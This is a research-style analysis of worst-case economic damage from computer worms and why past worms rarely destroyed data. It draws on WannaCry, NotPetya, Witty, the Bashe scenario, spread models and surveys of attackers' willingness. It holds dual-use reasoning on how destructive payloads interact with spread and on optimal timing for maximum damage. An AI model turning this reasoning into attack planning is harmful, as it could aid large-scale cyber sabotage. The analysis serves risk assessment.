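Administrators responding to WannaCry had a patch to install. Without one, they could have done little except disconnect machines, which is itself disruptive. Neino told Congress that even with WannaCry nobody communicated a clear course of action, and that a worm with no kill switch, exploiting a flaw with no patch, could have caused "a complete breakdown of processes".

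Harm per machine would have fallen as more computers were infected, because the first infections cause much of a company's loss. A firm that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have to stop work, so losing the rest adds less harm. Cleanup also gets cheaper per machine, because technicians can reuse the same methods. Halstead and Righetti don't calculate this effect, but they guess that it makes damage above $100 billion less plausible.

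To illustrate how strong the effect could be, suppose that each tenfold rise in infections raised the damage only fourfold. Going from 230,000 machines to 148 million would then multiply WannaCry's $2 billion in damage by about 49, to $98 billion. If each tenfold rise raised the damage fivefold instead, the total would be about $184 billion. The true rate is unknown, and fairly small changes in it determine whether the worst case comes anywhere near OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars.

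Knock-on losses per company might instead rise as a worm spreads. When one shipping line goes down, its customers can book with a competitor, which picks up some of the lost revenue, but they can't do that if the worm has hit every large shipping line in the same week. The argument for falling harm is convincing for the direct cost to each company, but much weaker for the wider economy, where NotPetya did most of its measured damage.

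### What the worst-case studies assume

In *A Worst-Case Worm* (2004), Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson speculated that a worm with a highly destructive payload that attacked widely used Windows services could do $50 billion or more in direct damage to the United States. That would be more than $80 billion in today's money. The estimate leaves out damage to other countries and losses to businesses whose own computers were not infected.

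Some worms from that period and just after it spread widely enough for such an attack. Conficker infected about 10 million machines in 2008, and its owners never used them for anything major. At NotPetya's estimated $17,000 per infection, destroying the data on all of them would have cost $170 billion. That figure is surely too high for 2008, and the discount for scale applies here too. Still, an older worm could have reached its worst case with a different payload and no extra spread.

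CyRiM's *Bashe attack* (2019), a report by a Singapore insurance research project whose partners included Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, describes the most detailed scenario. In its scenario, criminals send ransomware by email. After one employee opens the message, the worm spreads through the company's network and mails itself to everyone in the victims' address books. In the mildest version, it encrypts 30 million devices within 24 hours, according to the Centre for Risk Studies' *CyRiM Scenario*.

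In the mildest version of CyRiM's scenario, malware attacks an operating system that runs on 43 percent of devices. It infects 250,000 companies and costs the world $85 billion, including $46 billion in the United States. In the second version, the share of devices rises to 97 percent and the cost to $159 billion. In the most severe, the malware also deletes backups, infects 613,000 companies and costs $193 billion. Most of the loss comes from interrupted business. Clean-up, at $350 a device, accounts for about a tenth of the total, and ransoms for about 1 percent. CyRiM presents the scenario as a stress test for insurers and warns that it is not a prediction.

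The Bashe figures come to about $2,600 to $2,800 per infected device, far below the $17,000 for NotPetya. Some of the assumptions look too mild for a worm that spreads without anyone clicking on anything. The modellers assumed that only about 15 percent of systems go down in the typical affected company, and they treated roughly 40 percent as the technical maximum. But as Halstead and Righetti point out, WannaCry reportedly infected 90 percent of the systems at the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica, and NotPetya 90 percent of the computers at one Ukrainian bank.

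The scenario's indirect losses are also small. In the mildest version, $59 billion of direct losses leads to $26 billion of indirect losses, or 44 cents for each dollar of direct losses. In the study of eight firms hit by NotPetya, customers lost about four dollars for each dollar the firms lost. At that ratio, the mildest Bashe attack would cost nearly $300 billion. The eight firms were unusually important to other businesses, so the ratio is probably too high for 250,000 companies of all kinds. But the gap is too wide to treat the Bashe totals as a firm upper limit.

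Halstead and Righetti also scale NotPetya up to the whole world in two ways. If the world had lost 0.5 percent of GDP, as Ukraine's finance minister suggested his country had, the cost would have been $408 billion. Johansmeyer considers a lower figure of 0.2 percent possible, which would give about $163 billion. Halstead and Righetti's second method starts with an official's claim that NotPetya permanently destroyed 5 percent of Ukraine's computers. The same share worldwide is 100 million machines, and they assume each would cost $500 to replace. They report a total of $25 billion, but 100 million machines at $500 each comes to $50 billion, not counting lost business.

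Halstead and Righetti judge that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya would have done damage on the order of $100 billion in 2017. Because defences have improved since then, they use about $150 billion as a rough upper bound for a worm today. That bound comes from the Bashe scenarios, although the most severe of them is higher. They also question Bashe's use of a worm that spreads by email, since one that needs no user action may spread more widely. The $150 billion figure is best read as a judgment about what is plausible, and a larger loss would not be very surprising.

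Companies that model risk for insurers have produced much lower estimates. In May 2017, RMS (2017) wrote that an attack with a zero-day and no kill switch would have been "many orders of magnitude higher". According to Insurance Times, RMS later modelled the attack and estimated that WannaCry cost $0.5 billion, and would have cost $3 billion without a kill switch or $3 billion to $6 billion if it had launched two months earlier. Each hypothetical changes only one thing, so neither describes a worst case.

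CyberCube's *Understanding Cyber Tail Risk with Counterfactual Analysis* estimates that US insurers would have paid $4.5 billion to $7.4 billion for WannaCry if Microsoft had received no early warning and the worm had had no kill switch. The middle estimate rises to $11.5 billion if the flaw is also a zero-day, and to $34.8 billion if the attackers are also as skilled as NotPetya's. These figures cover only claims on American cyber policies. In the Bashe scenarios, insurers cover just 9 to 14 percent of the economic loss. That share may be higher now that more companies buy cover, but the $34.8 billion estimate probably still implies a total loss well above $100 billion.

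| Study | Worst case considered | Result | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver and Paxson | Destructive worm in common Windows services | $50 billion or more | Other countries; indirect losses |
| CyRiM | Email ransomware on about 30 million devices or more | $85–193 billion | Deaths and injuries; spread without a click |
| CyberCube | WannaCry with a zero-day, no kill switch and better code | $34.8 billion in insured losses | Uninsured losses; other countries |
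| Halstead and Righetti | WannaCry or NotPetya without their errors and limits | Order of $100 billion in 2017; up to about $150 billion today | Deaths; national-security effects |

None of these totals includes the value of lives lost. CyRiM initially considered property damage, injury and death, but narrowed the project to risks that insurers could cover and actuaries could model. In its most severe scenario, health care loses $25 billion, as much as retail, but that figure consists of lost revenue and repair costs. During WannaCry, hospital staff lost access to MRI scanners and ambulances had to go elsewhere, according to Imperial College London's *NHS cyber-attacks could delay life-saving care and cost millions*. NHS data from that week showed no rise in deaths, but most hospitals were still working and could take diverted patients. The data are therefore weak evidence about how many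 people would die if an attack closed most of a country's hospitals at once.

The studies also focus on data and lost business, and don't model wrecked machinery or a long power cut. The lowest estimate in the 2015 Lloyd's blackout scenario is $243 billion, more than in any variant of the Bashe scenario.

Specialists think infections on this scale are possible but unlikely. In a 2025 survey by CyberCube and the reinsurer Munich Re, 93 cybersecurity experts thought that malware infecting a tenth of the world's systems would be surprising, and a quarter shocking but possible (ASIS's *Global Catastrophic Malware Attack Would Be Shocking, Not Impossible, Study Suggests*). They considered reaching 5 percent within 12 hours extreme. The world has about 2 billion computers, so 5 percent is 100 million, and the S-curve's 148 million is at the far end of what they can imagine.

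### How much was luck and how much was choice

If the worst case was around $100 billion, NotPetya did about a tenth of the damage that was possible in 2017, and WannaCry did a few percent at most.

WannaCry did less damage than it could have, mostly because of luck. Its creators built in a kill switch that a researcher, Marcus Hutchins, could trigger by buying a domain name. The early discovery of the kill switch also owed something to skill, since looking for such domains was part of Hutchins's job. The worm was also launched after the patch had come out, but it could easily have been launched earlier. In RMS's *Reimagining the WannaCry Cyberattack* (2017), the catastrophe modeller Gordon Woo notes that the group that leaked the exploit had auctioned its Windows tools in January, two months before the patch. If WannaCry's creators had bought the exploit then, he thinks the worm might have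 infected ten times as many machines.

Estimates of how much WannaCry's kill switch helped vary widely. Without it, losses are six times as high in the RMS figures but only about twice as high in CyberCube's, going by the ranges in Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine's *Luck will run out* (2025). Halstead and Righetti suggest there would have been 50 to 200 times as many infections. These estimates are easier to reconcile if each extra infection adds less to the total loss than the one before. In CyberCube's model, the attackers' limited skill reduced losses more than the kill switch did, since better code triples the loss even with every other safeguard removed.

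The attackers' own choices explain more of why NotPetya did not spread further. Nobody stopped it, but it ran out of machines to infect because the attackers had distributed it through Ukrainian software and made it search only local networks. They were reckless about foreign companies with Ukrainian offices, but they did not set out to hit the whole world. Defenders were not responsible for that restraint, and an attacker with wider aims would have no reason to show it.

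CyberCube says WannaCry was "absolutely not" a near miss for its most extreme scenario, which occurs about once in 1,100 years in its model. CyberCube's Brittany Baker later called the individual steps to that scenario "somewhat small changes", Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine reported. The two statements are compatible, because each change was small but the worst case needed all of them together.

Even then, most of the estimates stay below $200 billion. Damage in 2017 would probably have stayed below OpenAI's threshold, though only narrowly if knock-on losses were anywhere near as large as NotPetya's. It would have been far below the $10 trillion that Bostrom and Ćirković had in mind.

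## Why fast-spreading worms rarely carried destructive payloads

WannaCry and NotPetya were unusual among large worms because they destroyed data. Halstead and Righetti class only 4 of the 17 worms in Johansmeyer's first dataset as data-damaging, and the other two date from 2000 and 2001. A fast worm can infect its next victims long before the first machine fails, so the common explanation that a worm stops itself from spreading when it wrecks its host is true only of slow worms. In 2004, the Witty worm spread worldwide in 45 minutes while overwriting its victims' hard drives.

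### How many large worms destroyed data

The two earlier data-damaging worms, ILOVEYOU and SirCam, spread by email. SirCam infected about 2.3 million computers and, under certain conditions, tried to delete all the files on a machine. Most of the other 13 worms in the dataset did their damage by clogging networks, sending spam or flooding chosen websites with traffic.

The count could be off by one or two, because a bug disabled part of SirCam's payload and sources classify Klez, an email worm of 2001, differently. Halstead and Righetti do not count Klez as data-damaging, but Weaver and colleagues list it among the programs that carried a time-delayed data eraser. A destructive worm can reach the dataset's $800 million cutoff by infecting fewer machines than other worms, so the dataset may overstate how often widespread worms destroyed data. But it leaves out destructive worms that stayed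 small, such as Witty.

In 2003, the E-Commerce Times article *Does the Killer Worm Really Exist?* observed that a worm might spread rapidly or be very destructive, but that none had done both equally well. SQL Slammer and SoBig.F spread quickly across the internet without destroying data, while the Magistr worm was highly destructive but reached far fewer machines. ILOVEYOU doesn't fit this division well, because it corrupted documents on an enormous scale in 2000.

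In a *Technology Review* column, Garfinkel (2003) called the payloads of Code Red, Nimda, Klez and Slammer "duds". Each of these worms gained administrator privileges on the machines it infected and could have scrambled financial data or erased the operating system, but nearly all the harm came from the spreading itself.

In *Thoughts of mass destruction*, an essay for the trade journal *Virus Bulletin*, Cooper (2005) asked why nobody had followed the example of CIH, a 1998 virus also known as Chernobyl. CIH could overwrite the BIOS, the built-in program that starts a computer, leaving the machine unable to boot. Its source code was freely available. Cooper, who worked for the antivirus company Sophos, noted that motherboard makers had made such attacks harder, but suspected that virus writers simply no longer wanted to carry them out.

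Weaver and colleagues found that by far the most common payload was a missing or broken one. They explain the broken ones by noting that a mistake in the spreading code usually stops a worm early, while a worm with a mistake in its payload can still spread and become famous. This explains part of SirCam's failure, but not the many worms written without destructive code.

### When a destructive payload stops a worm

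By 2004, many people thought worm authors had to leave infected computers working. The security news site HITB called this "a basic tenet of modern malicious worms". In July 2005, Petri Helenius wrote on a mailing list for network operators that destructive worms don't usually spread widely "because they don't survive long".

A simple model shows when this is right. Suppose an infected machine takes an average time $\tau$ to infect another one early in the outbreak, when nearly all the vulnerable machines are still clean. Suppose also that it runs for an average time $L$ before the payload disables it. The number of machines it infects in that time is, on average,

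$$R = \frac{L}{\tau}$$

The worm grows only if $R$ is greater than 1. Below that, each generation of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. Above it, and if nobody patches or cleans any machines, the worm eventually infects a share $z$ of the vulnerable machines, where

$$z = 1 - e^{-Rz}$$

The table applies this to two invented worms, one that takes ten seconds to find its next victim and one that takes a day.

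| Time to infect the next machine | Time before the machine fails | $R$ | Share of vulnerable machines infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 minute | 6 | 99.7% |
| 10 seconds | 1 hour | 360 | Practically all |
| 1 day | 1 hour | 0.04 | Almost none |
| 1 day | 2 days | 2 | 80% |
| 1 day | 30 days | 30 | Practically all |

The fast worm can destroy each machine a minute after infecting it and still reach nearly all of them. If it waits an hour, the destruction slows its early growth by only 0.3 percent. The slow worm dies out if it destroys machines after an hour, because it infects only one new machine for every 24 it destroys. If it started on 1,000 computers, it would reach only about 43 more. If it waits two days, it spreads, but infections double every 33 hours, compared with every 17 if it destroyed nothing.

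Code Red, which took twelve hours to spread, falls between these cases. That pace implies that each infected server took roughly 45 minutes to infect another at the start. A version that disabled each server half an hour after infecting it would have died out, but one that waited three hours would have had an $R$ of about 4 and reached 98 percent of vulnerable servers.

The trade-off is weakest for the worms that could do the most harm. Weaver and colleagues point out that a scanning worm spreads at a rate proportional to the number of vulnerable machines. If ten times as many machines are vulnerable, random guesses hit one ten times as often, and $\tau$ falls to a tenth. A flaw in very common software therefore gives a worm more targets and makes destroying them less of a hindrance to its spread.

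An attacker can also shorten the search. Stephen (2005), replying to Helenius on the mailing list, objected that the argument assumes a worm has to find its victims, when a government or criminal group might already have identified the vulnerable machines.

The model is also based on the assumption that destroying data disables the machine, which is often false. Computers with corrupted documents can still send email, as those infected by ILOVEYOU did. WannaCry encrypted files and kept looking for new machines. NotPetya did make computers unusable, but only after it finished searching the local network.

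### Slow programs and delayed damage

CIH spread slowly but still did widespread damage. It infected program files and often reached new computers in illegally copied software, so its spread depended on people passing files around. Researchers isolated it in June 1998, but the most widespread version did nothing destructive until 26 April 1999, when it damaged hundreds of thousands of computers.

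In the model, such a delay increases $L$. It also gives defenders longer to find and remove the program. David Perry of the antivirus company Trend Micro told E-Commerce Times that trigger dates had once let viruses spread before anyone noticed them. By 2003, he said, antivirus companies were sending updates within minutes.

Khouzani, Sarkar and Altman, in *Maximum Damage Malware Attack in Mobile Wireless Networks*, worked out this trade-off mathematically. They model a network whose devices are vulnerable, infected, recovered or dead. With constant rates of spreading, clean-up and destruction, their equation for the infected share $I$ becomes

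$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta S I - bI - \nu I$$

Here $S$ is the share of devices still vulnerable, $\beta$ is the rate at which the worm spreads, $b$ is the rate at which owners clean infected devices, and $\nu$ is the rate at which the worm kills them. Infections grow only while $\beta S$ exceeds $b + \nu$. This is the condition $R > 1$, with clean-up added as a second way for the worm to lose devices. If $\beta$ is hundreds of times larger than $\nu$, killing devices barely slows the spread.

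Khouzani and his co-authors then ask how an attacker could cause the most damage. They prove that the best strategy is to destroy no devices until a certain moment and then destroy them at the maximum rate. Owners may clean a device while the attacker waits, and under some conditions it is best not to wait at all. The proof is for an attacker who knows everything about the network and its defences, which no real worm author does. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a worm is harmless just because it has done nothing yet. Conficker's owners, for example, could have used their idle botnet destructively at any time.

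Magistr is consistent with the trade-off but is weak evidence for it. E-Commerce Times gives no infection count for Magistr, and a worm may infect few machines because it spreads badly rather than because it disables them.

### The Witty worm

Witty attacked firewall and intrusion-detection products made by Internet Security Systems (ISS). On 8 March 2004, researchers at the company eEye found the flaw that the worm would use. ISS released a corrected version the next day, and eEye described the flaw publicly on 18 March. The worm appeared on the evening of 19 March, US Pacific time. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) called this the shortest known interval between the disclosure of a flaw and the release of a worm that used it.

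The ISS products inspected network traffic for signs of attack, and the flaw was in the part that read messages from the chat service ICQ. A single packet made to look like an ICQ message could take over a machine. The owner did not have to click on anything or even use ICQ. Each copy of the worm sent itself to 20,000 random addresses and then tried to overwrite a random 64-kilobyte block of a disk. It repeated this until the computer crashed or someone restarted it.

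Shannon and Moore tracked the Witty worm with a "network telescope", a large block of internet addresses that almost no real computers use. Nearly all traffic to such addresses is suspicious, and this block received about one in every 256 packets the worm sent to random addresses. They estimate that the worm infected at most 12,000 machines, nearly every vulnerable one, and peaked after about 45 minutes. At the peak, the infected machines were together sending more than 11 million packets a second.

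We can estimate $\tau$ from these measurements. With 12,000 vulnerable machines among about 4.3 billion addresses, roughly one random guess in 360,000 would hit a target. The average infected machine sent 970 packets a second at the peak of the spread. At that rate, it would have taken about six minutes to find a victim early in the outbreak. Starting from the 160 machines that Shannon and Moore saw in the first 30 seconds, an S-curve with this value of $\tau$ reaches 95 percent of the vulnerable machines in 45 minutes, in line with what they observed.

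The payload worked far more slowly than that. Half the infected machines were still active twelve hours after the outbreak began. Over the whole outbreak, the average machine sent 357 packets a second, fast enough to find about 40 victims in twelve hours if enough uninfected machines had remained. Most machines were slower than average, and one that sent only 11 packets a second would have found little more than one victim in the same time. Machines with fast connections therefore caused most of the infections, but $R$ for the worm as a whole was still far above 1.

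Shannon and Moore think the payload was the main reason infected machines disappeared so quickly, although network filtering and clean-up helped. The payload therefore shortened the outbreak, but by the time it had much effect, the worm had almost no new machines left to infect. Nicholas Weaver and Dan Ellis likewise conclude in their 2004 USENIX article, *Analyzing the Attacker*, that the payload did immediate damage without significantly slowing the spread.

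The victims were all running security software, so they had been more careful than most computer users. Patching in time would still have been difficult. The corrected version had been out for ten days, but the public had known about the flaw for only one, and the release notes for BlackICE, one of the main products, did not mention a security fix. Shannon and Moore argued that a system in which ordinary users must watch for flaws and install patches themselves had "failed spectacularly".

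Researchers disagree about how the outbreak started. The telescope recorded 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds, far too many for one copy of the worm to have found by guessing addresses at random. Shannon and Moore inferred that the attacker either had a list of targets or already controlled a set of machines. In *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005) went further and concluded that the attacker had deliberately targeted a US military base.

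Errata Security (2014) offers a better explanation. Some ISS products monitored all the traffic on a network, so a packet sent to any address on that network could infect them. A sensor that monitors 16 million addresses is 16 million times as likely to receive a random packet as a computer with one address. The US Army had many such sensors and managed them through addresses assigned to Fort Huachuca in Arizona, which made the infections look like an attack on one base.

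The packets support this account. Witty padded each packet with leftover data from the infected machine's memory, and later copies carried some of that data. If the worm had first infected a hundred machines from a target list, its packets should have contained about a hundred different patterns of leftover data, but Errata Security found only two. If that is right, Witty's author didn't need a target list or a network of hijacked machines to get a fast start. The USENIX article had already estimated that the worm would have spread worldwide in under two hours even from a single starting point.

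Witty also had a flaw that spared roughly a tenth of the vulnerable machines. Its author built each address from parts of two random numbers, apparently following textbook advice that did not suit the purpose. Kumar and colleagues found that, as a result, the worm could never generate about 10 percent of all internet addresses.

Witty's damage stayed small mainly because few people used the software it attacked. Even at NotPetya's estimated $17,000 per infection, its 12,000 infections would have cost about $200 million, well below the cutoff for Johansmeyer's dataset. Shannon and Moore called Witty the first widespread internet worm with a destructive payload, which is true only if email worms such as ILOVEYOU don't count. Still, Witty combined wide spread with a destructive payload, which E-Commerce Times had failed to find a few months earlier.

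### What the trade-off leaves unexplained

If worm authors had left out destructive payloads mainly to keep their worms spreading, the fastest worms should have been the most destructive, because a destructive payload would have hindered their spread the least. The dataset shows no such pattern before 2017. Five of its 15 worms from 1999 to 2008 could spread without user action: Code Red, Nimda, Slammer, Sasser and Conficker. None of these five destroyed data. The other ten relied on people opening emails or falling for similar tricks, and two of them, ILOVEYOU and SirCam, did destroy data. This sample is too small to show that slower worms were more destructive, but it doesn't support the technical explanation.

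Destructive code was not hard to write, either. Chris Wysopal, then director of research at the security company @stake, told E-Commerce Times there was "nothing technologically challenging" about making a worm destructive. Weaver and colleagues note that an attacker can develop and test the damaging part on a single computer, without releasing anything.

Some worm writers may have spared their hosts because they believed that damaging them would slow the spread, even when their worms were fast enough for this not to matter. That would still have been a choice, not a technical limit. Wysopal attributed the lack of destructive worms to their writers, who "don't seem to be of a destructive nature". Witty's author was an exception, but the flaw Witty exploited happened to be in a niche security product rather than in Windows, so fewer machines were exposed.

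## What worm authors wanted and what held them back

Attackers who could build a devastating worm usually had good reasons not to release one. Governments feared retaliation and damage to their own countries, while criminals made more money when nobody noticed them. Lone hackers had less to lose, and a few set out to destroy things, but since about 2009 they have mostly lacked the means to launch a large worm. Restraint therefore explains only part of why worms haven't done more damage.

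### Motives behind the large worms

Halstead and Righetti looked for a motive behind each of the 17 worms in Johansmeyer's first dataset. They distinguished an attacker's ultimate aim from foreseen side effects and from accidents. North Korea apparently released WannaCry to raise money, and severe economic harm was a foreseeable side effect. Russia released NotPetya to damage Ukraine, and the harm to Russian companies was an accident.

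| Aim | Clear cases | Possible cases |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Mimail, Storm Worm, Conficker, WannaCry | SoBig, MyDoom |
| Damage to a chosen target | Yaha, NotPetya | Code Red, MyDoom |
| Widespread destruction | None | Melissa, ILOVEYOU, Code Red, Sasser |
| Proof of hacking skill | None | ILOVEYOU, Sasser |

Worm authors clearly wanted money in about a quarter of cases. In another quarter, they may have wanted to cause widespread destruction, but no case of this is certain.

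Nobody knows why the other five worms (Klez, Nimda, SirCam, SQL Slammer and Swen) were released. Halstead and Righetti see no obvious way these worms could have made money, so they assume the worm writers wanted to cause widespread destruction or show off. That inference is weak. Swen switched off antivirus programs and firewalls, which would have helped anyone who wanted to install spam software later. A worm with no visible purpose can also be an experiment that got out of hand, as the Morris worm was.

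### Lone hackers

Lone hackers probably wrote most of the large worms before 2005, and reputation seems to have mattered a lot to them. According to Weaver and colleagues, the student who wrote ILOVEYOU had proposed it as a thesis project. He apparently released it to prove his skill, and the authorities suspected that Sasser's author had the same motive. A worm that reaches half a million computers demonstrates skill even if it erases nothing, which may be why so few lone hackers added destructive code.

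Worm authors had reason to fear prosecution. A court convicted Robert Morris, and Melissa's author took a plea deal. But punishment was far from certain. Halstead and Righetti cannot say with confidence what kind of attacker was responsible for nine of the 17 large worms.

In October 2001, members of a mailing list wondered why no extremist had yet brought down the internet with a worm. Adrian Tymes (2001) replied that anyone with the skill to do great harm in a field could usually gain more by working in it honestly. This probably keeps the number of attackers down, but a single exception could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Weaver and colleagues imagined an attacker like Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who spent years making bombs by hand. They thought that a truly destructive worm would take patience that is rare but does exist.

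EternalRocks was a powerful worm that its author abandoned, apparently because of publicity. It appeared in May 2017, a month after the leak of the US National Security Agency's hacking tools, and used seven of them, whereas WannaCry used two. It had no destructive payload, but some security commentators thought the author was preparing a base for later attacks, according to Computer Weekly's *EternalRocks author throws in the towel after media attention*, and the press worried that an armed version would be worse than WannaCry. About a week after the first reports, the author shut the operation down and left a message denying any malicious intent (IBTimes UK's *Has EternalRocks been shut down?*). It is unclear whether the author lost their nerve or had never planned any harm, and whether one person or several wrote the worm.

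BrickerBot's author, a person or group using the name "The Janit0r", showed no such restraint and claimed to have destroyed more than 10 million internet-connected devices since November 2016. BGD e-GOV CIRT's *BrickerBot Author Retires Claiming to Have Bricked over 10 Million IoTs* describes how the program scanned the internet for vulnerable devices, broke in and overwrote their storage with random data. BrickerBot is not usually counted as a worm, and the 10 million figure is its author's own, but it is good evidence that some hackers will destroy other people's equipment on a large scale if they can. The author eventually retired too, after admitting to having probably attracted attention and publishing the code, which reportedly contained at least one zero-day exploit (Slashdot's *Author of BrickerBot Malware Retires, Says He Bricked 10 Million IoT Devices*).

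### Criminal groups

Most criminal worms made money from computers that kept working. SoBig turned infected computers into relays for spam. The Russian group behind Storm Worm charged customers for denial-of-service attacks on anti-spam websites and security companies. Wiping the infected computers would have ended both businesses.

Ransomware is different because it makes money by damaging data. A worm lets a ransomware gang reach more victims, but the gang then has to conduct thousands of small negotiations instead of a few large ones. The worm may also spread to computers in the country that shelters the gang, and the government there might then stop tolerating the gang.

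Criminals have good reason to avoid that kind of attention. Russia rarely prosecutes cybercriminals, but it arrested the DarkSide ransomware group after its attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, caused a diplomatic incident. That attack did not involve a worm. Another ransomware group, BlackMatter, avoided attacking certain industries for this reason.

Conficker became useless to its owners because it spread too well. The Ukrainian criminal group behind it wanted a botnet, but the worm infected far more computers than the group had intended, and security specialists around the world began to watch it. Halstead and Righetti, relying on the journalist Mark Bowden's account, write that the botnet became "too hot to use". The group feared prosecution and never launched a major attack with the botnet.

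Conficker is strong evidence that publicity can stop a criminal group from using a worm. It is weaker evidence of whether the group would have destroyed data, since a botnet's owners had little to gain from that.

### States

Governments have the most skilled hackers, but they have other uses for their best exploits. The NSA spied with EternalBlue for at least five years before it leaked. Releasing a worm that used EternalBlue would have revealed the flaw to Microsoft and ended the exploit's value for spying. Governments also tolerate spying by their rivals much more than destructive attacks.

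A state that does want to cause damage has to keep the worm under control. The United States and Israel managed this with Stuxnet, their worm against Iran's centrifuges. It also infected ordinary Windows computers, but its sabotage code acted only on industrial controllers set up like those at the Iranian plant.

That precision was expensive. Estimates of the malware's cost range from $3 million to $20 million in 2005 dollars, and the whole operation, including spies and mock centrifuges for testing, reportedly cost $1 billion to $2 billion. More generally, The Cipher Brief argues that confining an automated attack to its target takes extraordinary planning and intelligence.

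Russia did not confine NotPetya to Ukraine. The Cipher Brief judged that the Kremlin had apparently expected the worm to hit only Ukrainian businesses and government agencies, but it also infected Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft and the bank Sberbank. The evidence about Russian victims is not very good. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective* warns that one list of them comes from a blog comment that looks like the work of a troll farm, although other sources confirm several of the names. Such a list was useful to Russia, which pointed to infected Russian computers when it denied responsibility for the attack (Fortune, 2018).

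In a 2026 article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Johansmeyer estimates that NotPetya cost Russia about $245 million. He starts with Maersk and Merck, which he estimates lost 1 percent and 0.65 percent of a year's revenue. The same percentages of Rosneft's and Sberbank's revenue come to between $880 million and $1.4 billion. Both Russian companies kept operating, so he takes a fifth of the lower figure, or about $180 million. He adds about $65 million for 18 smaller victims.

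Much of this is guesswork, as Johansmeyer acknowledges. He chose the one-fifth share himself and estimated the number of Russian victims by doubling the ten he knew about. His figure for Merck also excludes the losses its insurers covered. Including them would raise Merck's loss to about 5 percent of revenue and the Russian total to about $1.9 billion. That total is surely too high, because it is slightly more than Russia reportedly lost to all cyberattacks in 2017, but it would still be only about 0.12 percent of Russia's GDP. Johansmeyer's broader conclusion that Russia could easily absorb the loss is therefore sound.

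It is harder to say whether the loss made Russia more cautious. Halstead and Righetti think the loss may partly explain why Russia has not released another such worm, but Johansmeyer thinks it was too small to change Russia's calculations. The Russian government might still have been alarmed to lose control of its own weapon, even if it lost little money.

Johansmeyer writes in *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* that fear of a runaway cyberweapon has led to "considerable restraint". He considers this fear exaggerated and wants governments to reconsider the taboo on such attacks. If they agree, they will have one less reason to hold back.

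North Korea has less to fear from releasing a worm than most states do. It has few computers connected to the internet, and sanctions have already cut it off from much of the world economy. Weaver and colleagues predicted in 2003 that worms would appeal to countries in this position, because they would have little to lose from infection or a counterattack. But a North Korean worm could hurt China, which provides aid and most of the country's trade.

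WannaCry was also a poor way to raise money. The Bitcoin addresses linked to it received only about $250,000, roughly a dollar for each infected machine, and it is unclear whether North Korea cashed any of it out. By contrast, North Korean hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in a targeted attack. In 2025 they took up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange, although they may not be able to keep all of it.

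WannaCry would have earned North Korea more ransom money without the mistakes in its code and payment system, but these figures still give North Korea a good reason to prefer targeted theft.

### Estimates of each group's willingness

Halstead and Righetti estimated the probability that at least one attacker of a given kind would be willing to launch a data-damaging worm within a year, if able to. They also asked 4 cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) the same question. The table gives the median answers from this second round of their survey, held in December 2025 and January 2026. The numbers of attackers are rough estimates, also from the survey.

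| Type of attacker | Number | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Lone professional hackers | 10,000–100,000 | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Criminal and similar groups | 100–1,000 | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 10–50 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| The most capable states | About 5 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

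The high figures for lone hackers mostly reflect how many of them there are. If each of $n$ attackers independently has the same chance $q$ of being willing, the chance $W$ that at least one is willing is

$$W = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

For a million hobbyists, a $W$ of 99 percent requires a $q$ of about 1 in 220,000. For five leading states, a $W$ of 3 percent requires a $q$ of about 1 in 165. By Halstead and Righetti's numbers, a leading state is therefore over a thousand times more likely to be willing than any particular hobbyist. They acknowledge that their measure depends on group size and say that a separate term for group size might have been better.

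The estimates for lone hackers may be somewhat too high. Halstead and Righetti base them partly on four to nine worms that lone hackers released for destructive reasons between 1998 and 2005. But only two worms in the dataset from those eight years damaged data, or one every four years. The true rate of willingness was higher, because the count omits small worms such as Witty and some willing hackers must have lacked the skill. Among a million people, someone would still very likely be willing.

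The estimates for criminal groups range from 4 to 90 percent, perhaps partly because this category also includes industrial spies and well-funded terrorists. Weaver and colleagues thought that worms would suit terrorists who wanted to cause economic damage, but no terrorist group is known to have launched a major one. Bombs and guns may achieve more for the same money, as the scholar Aaron Brantly argues in a passage that Johansmeyer quotes.

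Past behaviour fits the low estimate best. Halstead and Righetti think that some criminal groups were very likely able to launch such worms from 1998 to 2008, yet none released one that it expected to cause destruction on a national or global scale. If the chance had been 60 percent a year, we would expect such a release in six or seven of those eleven years. Cryptocurrency has since made ransoms much easier to collect, which gives criminals a stronger motive to encrypt data, so the low estimate may be out of date.

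The experts' 35 percent estimate for the most capable states is also hard to reconcile with the past. It implies a worm in about nine of the 26 years from 1998 to 2023, and Halstead and Righetti count only NotPetya. But 35 percent is the median of four people's answers, and individual estimates for every type of attacker ranged from nearly zero to more than 60 percent.

Johansmeyer also counts Yaha, a 2003 email worm, as a state attack. The worm flooded Pakistani websites with traffic but did not destroy data. He attributes it to India and suggests that it may be the only large-scale case of cyber war. Halstead and Righetti attribute it to the Indian Snakes, a hacker group retaliating against Pakistanis who had defaced Indian websites. Their account is more specific, and Weaver and colleagues also described Yaha's authors as unknown people who claimed to support Indian causes.

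### Whether restraint would survive a war

Most of the reasons for states to hold back are weaker in wartime. A government under attack has less to fear from retaliation and may want chaos in the enemy's economy. Russia released NotPetya while it was fighting Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti assume a 20 to 50 percent chance that one of the most capable states would use a destructive worm if it went to war with another. That is roughly 7 to 17 times their estimate for an ordinary year.

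However, nothing like NotPetya has happened since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Halstead and Righetti cite research from that year that found Russia had not used worms again, and they know of no other state that has done so. A small exception came at the start of the invasion, when attackers erased Ukrainian computers with a program called HermeticWiper and a companion worm helped it spread, but only within local networks.

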